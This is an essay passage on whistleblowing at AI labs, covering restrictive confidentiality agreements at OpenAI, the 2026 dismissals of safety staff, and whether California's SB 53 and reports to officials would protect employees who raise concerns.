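In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

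The OpenAI whistleblowers offered few specifics when they went public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying news story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Restrictive agreements may explain some of that vagueness, since the details an outsider needs to check a claim are often the ones an employee has promised to keep secret.

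Employees also risk their jobs, although outsiders can rarely establish why a company dismissed someone. Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to CNN (2026).

In October OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) found no statement from the researchers, and OpenAI has not said what the information was. They may have been trying to warn someone about a danger or been careless with a trade secret. SB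 53 would probably not have protected them in either case, because a private safety organisation is not among the recipients it lists.

Protected reports to officials could be more useful than anonymous accounts in the press, because officials can demand the records behind them. By California's account, its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little new information. But an employee who could safely tell investigators that a particular log or email existed would let them request that specific record.
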